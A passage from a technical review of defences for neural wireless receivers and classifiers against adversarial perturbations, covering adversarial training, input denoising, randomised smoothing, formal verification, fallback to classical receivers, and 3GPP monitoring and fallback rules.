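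Under FGSM at 0.005, the two-step system raised accuracy from 10% to about 60%. On clean signals at high SNR, it reached about 76%, compared with roughly 80% for the ordinary classifier, and the loss was larger between −10 and 10 dB. Under DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, a system trained on FGSM was only 8% more accurate than the ordinary classifier, while one trained on DeepFool reached 57% at high SNR.

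The abstract describes the attacker as having perfect knowledge of the defender, but in the procedure the attacker steals the network before the defender retrains it. An attacker who stole the final system could target the retrained classifiers or make the budget estimator select the wrong one.

### Cleaning the input first

A defence can leave the original network unchanged and put another network in front of it to remove the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a denoising autoencoder, which restored accuracy to 50% at a budget of 0.001 but left it near 10% at larger budgets.

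*T-ADD* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with a transformer for direction-of-arrival estimation, which finds the angle from which a signal reaches an antenna array. The estimator takes the covariance matrix of the signals at eight antennas. The transformer learns to reconstruct the clean matrix from both clean and perturbed versions, with a weight of 0.25 on the clean examples. A higher weight reduced the reconstruction error on clean inputs but increased it under attack.

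With one source at an SNR of 6 dB, a PGD perturbation 10 dB below the input signal raised the root-mean-square error to 8.62 degrees, and the defence reduced it to 1.41. Against MIM, an attack left out of training, the defence reduced the error from 9.48 to 1.61 degrees. On clean signals at 4 dB, it lowered the share of estimates within the accepted error by only 1.56 percentage points with one source and 1.83 with two.

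Zheng and colleagues designed the perturbations to fool the estimator alone, without the transformer in front of it. They write an objective that would include the transformer in the attack, but replace it with the simpler reconstruction loss because the full problem is intractable. One result suggests that their attacks are weak against the combined system, because they reduced its error when leaving the signal unchanged would have kept the error higher. On an unevenly spaced array with two sources, the defended system's error was 1.00 degrees on clean signals, 0.91 under PGD and 0.81 under MIM.

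The comparison with standard adversarial training is also hard to use. With two sources and 16-QAM signals, the undefended estimator got all clean inputs right, the adversarially trained one got 57% right, and the randomly smoothed one got none right. Losses this large are more likely due to poor training settings than to an unavoidable tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

The transformer also slows estimation. On a high-end graphics card, each estimate took 14.06 milliseconds with the defence and 0.40 without it. A 5G slot with 30 kHz subcarrier spacing lasts half a millisecond, so a defence this slow could not keep up if it processed slots one at a time.

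### What randomised smoothing certifies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. The receiver adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of its input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p > \tfrac12$ under the added noise, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

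Kim and colleagues applied the method to their modulation classifier. Training on extra copies with a little noise added ($\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.005) improved accuracy at every perturbation strength they tested. They attribute the lack of any loss in accuracy without an attack to the training set having fewer examples than the network has weights. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the classifier resisted strong perturbations better but weak ones less well.

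In operation, the researchers classified 20 noisy copies of a signal and tested whether the lead of the most common answer could be due to chance. In one example, 14 copies gave the correct modulation and 6 gave the attacker's. If both answers were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time. This is above the 5% limit, so the classifier declined to answer. In another example, all 20 copies gave the correct modulation, and the researchers describe the result as certified with 95% confidence.

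That test certifies only the vote. Kim and colleagues report no radius, but the formula gives an estimate. If all 20 copies agree, $p$ is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, so $R$ is about $1.1\sigma$, or 0.0011. If values in this dataset are typically about 0.006 in size, an input of 256 values has length 0.1, and the radius corresponds to a PSR of about −39 dB. A perturbation as strong as the receiver's noise at an SNR of 10 dB is about 30 times as long as this radius.

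Covering that perturbation would require far more added noise. Even when all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is only $3.4\sigma$. The perturbation's norm is 16 times the receiver noise's per-dimension standard deviation, so $\sigma$ would have to be 4.7 times that standard deviation. The added noise would lower the effective SNR from 10 dB to about −4 dB. Zhang and colleagues also object to certified defences in radio because a receiver has no reliable limit on how strong an attacker's signal can be.

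### Verifying a network after training

Formal verification bounds a network's output for every perturbed input in a region. Shen and Li (2025), in *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks*, use interval analysis to do this for neural channel decoders under attacks within a given power range. They propose the verified upper bound as a measure of a decoder's robustness.

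Interval analysis replaces each input with a range and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. These ranges are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose one neuron outputs $x$, another outputs $-x$, and the next layer adds them. For $x$ between −1 and 1 the sum is always 0, but interval analysis treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate with depth.

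Tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, so terms such as $x$ and $-x$ cancel. A rectified linear unit whose input range includes zero is not linear over that range, so the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines. If the final bound on the error is below the acceptable level, the verifier has proved the network safe in that region. Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the network might be unsafe or the bound might be too loose.

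*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) extended these methods to the decoder of a learned image link. The largest decoder has 143,400 weights and receives 256 complex symbols. The input region includes changes of up to three standard deviations of the channel noise in each real and imaginary part, and a rotation of the whole signal by a small phase error.

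After ordinary training, the certified limit on the average pixel error was above 1, which is useless because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues retrained the decoder with a penalty on its largest possible gain, which they bounded by multiplying the largest gains of the individual layers. The gain bound fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified limit fell to 0.08. They report that the penalty preserved image quality at the weight they chose, while higher weights ruined it. The ordinary decoder had trained on noisy channels, so its bound of 215.6 does not support the argument that training with channel noise forces the gain to be small. The true gain may still be much lower than the bound, because the layers rarely all reach their largest gain on the same input.

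A phase error rotates all 256 symbols together, but a separate range for each symbol ignores this. Describing the rotation by a single complex number instead reduced the median certified error of the large decoder from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, it increased the number of cases proved safe from 19 to 192.

The certificate also holds under attack, provided that the noise and the attack together stay inside the region. Ordinary noise alone often leaves the region, because it stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time for one value but only about 25% of the time for all 512 values at once. In a test between two software-defined radios, the worst observed error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. The test had no attacker, so it checked the channel model but not the decoder's resistance to attack.

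### Which gains survive a redesigned attack

The table lists the costs and gains, including those of Zhai and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Budget | Benign cost | Gain under attack | Attack redesigned for the defended system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonça and colleagues, adversarial training | At most 0.01 per value of the least-squares estimate | None visible | Lower estimation error, plotted only | Unclear |
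| Autoencoder study, fixed perturbations | Universal perturbation | Considerable rise in BLER | Large on familiar perturbations, none on unfamiliar ones | No |
| Autoencoder study, generator | Universal perturbation | Little | BLER close to the no-attack level on unfamiliar perturbations | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, two-step classifier | 0.005 per value (PSR at least −10 dB) | About 4 points of accuracy at high SNR, more at lower SNR | Accuracy from 10% to about 60% | No |
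| Zheng and colleagues, input cleaning | PSR −10 dB at the network's input | Under 2 points of accuracy, 14 ms per estimate | Error from 8.62 to 1.41 degrees | No |
| Kim and colleagues, smoothing | Range of strengths at 10 dB SNR | None at small $\sigma$ | Higher accuracy, plotted only | Not specified |
| Le and colleagues, gain penalty | Three noise standard deviations per value | Small at the chosen weight | Certified error from above 1 to 0.08 | Not needed |
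| Zhai and colleagues, alternating training | PSR −4 dB, transmitted | 2.0 dB in NMSE | 3.15 dB in NMSE | Yes |

Only two of these gains clearly hold against attacks adapted to the defense. Zhai and colleagues measured theirs with a new attacker trained against the defended networks. The bound from Le and colleagues holds for every perturbation in its region, so no redesigned attack can exceed it there.

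The other gains hold against the attacks the researchers used, but an attack redesigned for the defence could remove some or all of them. In most of these studies, the redesign would take little extra work. For the direction-of-arrival defence, the attacker would compute one gradient through the transformer and the estimator together. For the autoencoder, the attacker could run the perturbation search on the generator-trained decoder. Zhang and colleagues could give the attacker the retrained classifiers and the budget estimator.

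## Runtime checks and fallback to a classical receiver

Engineers can run a classical receiver beside a neural one and choose between their outputs in every slot, instead of making the neural receiver robust. This keeps the neural receiver's gain when it works and uses the classical output when it fails. Elnashar built such a combination and tested it in the 16 attack-free scenarios mentioned earlier.

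### Where the two receivers differ

The neural receiver is the public DeepRx model. The classical receiver estimates the channel at the pilots by least squares, interpolates linearly between them and equalises each subcarrier separately. Each scenario changes one setting of a common baseline, such as the delay spread (how far apart in time the echoes arrive) or the Doppler shift (how fast movement changes the channel). The table gives the SNR at which each receiver reaches a BLER of 10%. "Fail" means that the receiver did not reach that BLER at any SNR up to 18 dB. The last two columns describe the combined receiver, which uses a detector explained below.

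| Scenario | Classical (dB) | Neural (dB) | Combined (dB) | Slots sent to the classical receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scenarios with a tie | 4.5 to 10.5 | 4.5 to 10.5 | 4.5 to 10.5 | 6% to 24% |
| Delay spread 30 ns | 14.2 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 19.6% |
| Delay spread 100 ns | 12.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 18.7% |
| Doppler shift 200 Hz | 12.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 13.5% |
| QPSK instead of 16-QAM | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0% |
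| Third pilot symbol in the slot | 6.4 | Fail | 6.4 | 94.7% |
| Doppler shift 500 Hz | Fail | 12.4 | Fail | 60.5% |

In the last two rows, one receiver works and the other fails completely. The network cannot process 64-QAM, which Elnashar's abstract lists among the results but the benchmark leaves out. The sixteenth scenario is the 500 Hz Doppler shift, or about 154 km/h at the simulated 3.5 GHz.

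The gains and ties are less certain than they look, because the simulated SNRs are 2 dB apart and Elnashar interpolated between them. Of the 30 SNRs at which the classical or neural receiver reached 10% BLER, 29 lie 0.2 to 0.5 dB above a simulated point. Interpolation gives that result whenever the BLER drops from near 1 to near 0 within one step. The true difference could therefore be almost 2 dB where a tie is reported, and a reported 2 dB gain could be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 4 dB. The two complete failures don't depend on the step size, because they persist over many SNRs.

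### Silent failure

With a third pilot symbol, every block from the neural receiver failed at every SNR from 4 dB upwards, while the classical receiver made no block errors at 8 dB. The network's output had the right shape, no numerical errors and LLRs of the usual size. Elnashar calls this a silent failure, because no check on the network's output alone would reveal it. The 64-QAM case is a hard failure, because the network produces four values per cell instead of the six that 64-QAM needs, and the software stops with an error.

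The network's training data had only one or two pilot symbols per slot. The receiver has to know the pilot layout to find the pilots, so it could compare the layout with a list of those used in training and catch this failure without a statistical test. This check would not detect a designed perturbation, which does not change the layout.

Another possible repair is to add a small learned correction to each LLR, with a limit on its size so that the correction cannot do much harm. Elnashar shows why this doesn't work on bits that are confidently wrong. The limit in the study is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which changes the odds of a bit by at most a factor of four. If the LLR should be positive and the network outputs −5, the corrected value is at most −3.61 and the bit is still wrong. The bit error rate (BER) after correction therefore satisfies

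$$\mathrm{BER} \ge p_{\mathrm{cw}},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{cw}}$ is the share of bits whose LLR has the wrong sign and is larger than the limit. With the third pilot symbol, $p_{\mathrm{cw}}$ settled at about 7% at high SNR. A higher limit would let the correction flip these bits, but it could then also flip correct ones.

An error-correcting code can fix some wrong bits, but 7% is probably too many here. The code rate is about 0.65, and no code at that rate can reliably correct randomly placed errors in more than about 6.6% of the bits using only the signs of the LLRs. The magnitudes of the LLRs normally help by marking the doubtful bits, but the LLRs of these wrong bits have large magnitudes.

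### Two detectors

The combined receiver computes both sets of LLRs and passes one set, unchanged, to the decoder. Elnashar tested two rules for choosing.

The disagreement detector chooses the classical receiver if the two receivers' outputs have opposite signs on more than 5% of the bits, or 811 of 16,224. With the third pilot symbol, this restored the classical receiver's operating point of 6.4 dB. However, at SNRs between 8 and 18 dB, the detector chose the classical receiver in 84% to 100% of slots, depending on the SNR. Since the neural receiver failed on every block, the BLER must have been about 16% where the share was 84%, so the recovery is less complete than the 6.4 dB operating point implies.

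At a Doppler shift of 500 Hz, the classical receiver's output was close to random, so the two receivers often disagreed and the same detector discarded correct bits from the neural one. It still did so in 18% of slots at 18 dB, which kept the BLER above 10%.

The confidence detector compares the receivers' confidence only on the bits where they disagree. Their LLRs are on different scales, so the detector divides the size of each LLR by the median size for its receiver. Suppose the median is 4 for the classical receiver and 10 for the neural one, and a disputed bit has LLRs of −2 and +8. The normalised sizes are 0.5 and 0.8, so the bit counts as a vote for the neural receiver. The detector selects the neural receiver for the slot if it gets more than half the votes. At 500 Hz, this rule came within 0.06 dB of the neural receiver alone. With the third pilot symbol it partly failed, because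 many of the neural receiver's wrong bits had large LLRs and so counted as votes for it.

Changing the threshold of the disagreement detector did not solve the problem. Thresholds of 1% and 5% handled the third pilot symbol but not the fast-moving phone, while 20% and 50% did the reverse. At 10%, the receiver partly recovered in both cases. High disagreement shows that one receiver is wrong, but not which one. Combining the detectors did not help either. Requiring both to accept the neural output gave roughly the same results as the disagreement detector alone, and requiring only one gave the same results as the confidence detector. Elnashar suggests adding a signal that does not come from the LLRs, such as the output of a classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar received grids.

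On the test CPU, the scheme raised the whole chain's time per slot from 81.23 to 85.06 ms, which matches Elnashar's report that it adds less than 5% to the neural receiver's latency. On the test GPU, the time rose from 32.64 to 45.95 ms, or 41%. The detector took 0.18 ms of this and the classical receiver took 13.14 ms. Elnashar attributes much of the increase to data transfer and start-up overhead, which better software could reduce. Both platforms took far longer than the 1 ms that a slot lasts in this configuration.

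### What fallback gives against an attacker

A block from the combined receiver fails if the chosen output is wrong. Under any given perturbation,

$$\mathrm{BLER}_{\mathrm{combined}} \le \mathrm{BLER}_{\mathrm{classical}} + P(\text{neural output fails and the detector chooses it}).$$

Fallback therefore limits the loss to that of the classical receiver only if the last term is small, and an attacker can try to make it large. Both detectors are simple functions of the LLRs, which depend smoothly on the received signal, so the attacker can include the detector in the objective of a gradient search.

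The confidence detector looks like the weaker of the two. The margin attack of Saini and colleagues increases the neural receiver's confidence in wrong bits, which gives that receiver more votes even though the attack was not designed for this detector.

The disagreement detector should be harder to evade, because an attack that flips many bits triggers it. The attacker would have to break decoding while changing fewer than 811 bits relative to the classical output. This seems possible near the SNR at which blocks start to fail, because noise has already flipped many of the same bits in both outputs and the detector doesn't count these shared errors. A few hundred more errors could then be enough, particularly if they have large LLRs.

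Such failures can occur without an attacker, as in the QPSK scenario. At 2 dB, the neural receiver still lost more than 10% of blocks and the classical one lost fewer than 10%, yet the detector chose the classical receiver in only 2% of slots over the full SNR range.

An attacker can also trigger the detector on purpose to force a fallback to the classical receiver. This has almost no effect in the ten tied scenarios, and it removes the 1 to 2 dB gain in the three where the network helps. At 500 Hz it would break the link, because the classical receiver fails on about 95% of blocks. The attacker would only have to push the disagreement above 5% in slots where it is already high, which need not damage the neural receiver's output much.

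A perturbation on the pilots harms both receivers. If the margin attack put all its energy on the pilot symbols, a PSR of −10 dB over the slot would be −1.5 dB on the pilots. The least-squares estimate would have an error of about that size, and the classical receiver would probably fail as well. If both receivers misestimate the channel in the same way, they may even output the same wrong bits. Elnashar similarly notes that, for fast-moving phones, the scheme protects against failures of the network only while the classical receiver remains reliable.

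Fallback should help most against perturbations that the network is especially sensitive to but that barely affect a classical estimate. No published test shows how much of the damage from attacks on neural receivers comes from such perturbations. Measuring it would require running both receivers on the same perturbed signals, with perturbations designed to defeat the two combined.

The checksum would be a better way to choose between the two outputs than either detector. A receiver could decode the neural output first and decode the classical output only if the checksum fails. A block would then fail only if both outputs failed, apart from the roughly one in 17 million wrong blocks that pass a 24-bit checksum by chance. The last term in the inequality would nearly disappear, and an attacker would have no detector to target. Elnashar did not adopt this because a second decoding takes about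 9 ms on the test platforms. The receiver would need it only after a failure, but an attacker could cause a failure in every slot, so the hardware would have to be fast enough to decode twice per slot.

The classical receiver also needs enough pilots to estimate the channel, and the sparse or pilot-free transmissions proposed for 6G may not provide them. The transmitter would then have to return to a denser pilot grid before the receiver could fall back. This change requires signalling between the phone and base station and takes longer than a slot.

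### Monitoring and fallback in the 3GPP standards

A manufacturer can build a combined receiver like Elnashar's without support from the standard. 3GPP's rules concern functions that involve both the phone and the base station. 3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a draft of the Release 18 study report, defines the basic operations for managing AI models. Monitoring tracks how well a model performs, deactivation turns it off for a given feature, switching replaces it with another model, and fallback returns to operation without AI. Either the network or the phone can make the decision, and in some options the phone does not report it.

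The draft lists three ways to monitor CSI prediction, in which the phone forecasts the channel. The phone can report the result of its own check, a performance score, or its forecast together with the channel it later measured. In all three, the network decides whether to return to ordinary reporting. Monitoring data should arrive within tens of milliseconds to a few seconds, and the model's own output within a few milliseconds. A slot lasts a millisecond or less, so network-controlled fallback could leave a failing model in use for tens to thousands of slots.

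Release 19 specifies part of this, though not for channel estimators or neural receivers. Under 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the base station monitors its own beam management models and does not inform the phone of its decisions. It also starts monitoring of the phone's beam management models and decides what to do with the results. The phone reports which of its AI functions are applicable under current conditions. 3GPP applies similar procedures to CSI prediction.

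According to Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, the Release 19 and 20 work items include fallback but do not limit how long it may take. Kumar simulated 150 learned controllers in a simplified control loop and delayed the command to return to a trusted controller. With no delay, returning when performance crossed a threshold cut the total service shortfall from 47.0 to 20.5. A delay of five control steps removed almost all of this benefit, leaving the shortfall at 46.3. The steps have no fixed duration and the loop does not model a radio link, so the result shows only that timing can matter.

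A monitor that waits for a model's score to drop can also miss a mismatch between the model and the channel. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, simulated moving a CSI compression model trained for small urban cells to large ones. Switching to a model trained for large cells improved the similarity between the true and reconstructed beam directions by about 10%. But even without the switch, the old model's score could rise after the move, because the channel in large cells is simpler.

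A monitor can also miss an attack on the pilots. It needs a reference for the true channel, and for CSI compression this is the phone's own estimate from its pilots. If an attacker contaminates those pilots, the monitor compares the reconstruction with a wrong channel estimate, so it can detect errors that compression adds but not the error that the attacker put into the estimate. Reference signals sent at other times would help only if the attacker does not contaminate them too.

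Kumar also considers attacks on the control messages. An attacker who forges a fallback command takes away the benefit of the AI function, and one who forges a switch command can select a poor model. If only one side of an encoder–decoder pair switches, the two may no longer match. Blocking a genuine command leaves a failing model running, and falsifying monitoring data can make the network send a genuine but wrong command. Kumar recommends that each device be able to fall back by itself when a coordinated change times out. The standard protects the integrity of messages in the higher control layer, but not of commands in the layers below it. Lower-layer commands would be faster, but a fallback command sent that way would need its own protection.

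### Does any standard require a test against attacks?

As of late 2026, neither 3GPP nor ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, appears to require learned physical-layer components to pass a test against designed perturbations. Under 3GPP's drafting rules, technical reports such as TR 38.843 cannot contain mandatory requirements. The monitoring rules address changes in conditions. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* cites the simulator mismatch described earlier to justify Release 19's monitoring and retraining mechanisms.

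A 3GPP working group has discussed conformance tests for models updated after a phone is already in use. The options included repeating the tests before the new model goes live, and checking that monitoring detects a loss of performance and recovers from it. The second test could include a designed perturbation, but the listed options do not mention one.

ETSI's technical report *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* uses a classification of attacks on AI from NIST, the US standards agency. ETSI's technical reports set no requirements. One presentation at a US government meeting in February 2026 called for a validation framework for AI in telecommunications that would cover robustness and security, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *2026.02 IORS* (2026).

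The 6G study could change this for neural receivers. *Updates on observation for 6GR AI/ML use cases identification/categorization* (2025), a 3GPP moderator's draft, reports early results from 25 companies on AI receivers with sparser pilots, from 12 on pilots superimposed on data and from nine on transmission without pilots. It lists new demodulation requirements as a possible effect on the standard. The companies compared the AI receivers with conventional ones on squared error, bit and block error rates and throughput. In a separate 3GPP document, Huawei proposed that 6G should support fallback from every AI solution to the corresponding conventional one. The proposal does not specify how quickly the fallback should happen or who should trigger it.
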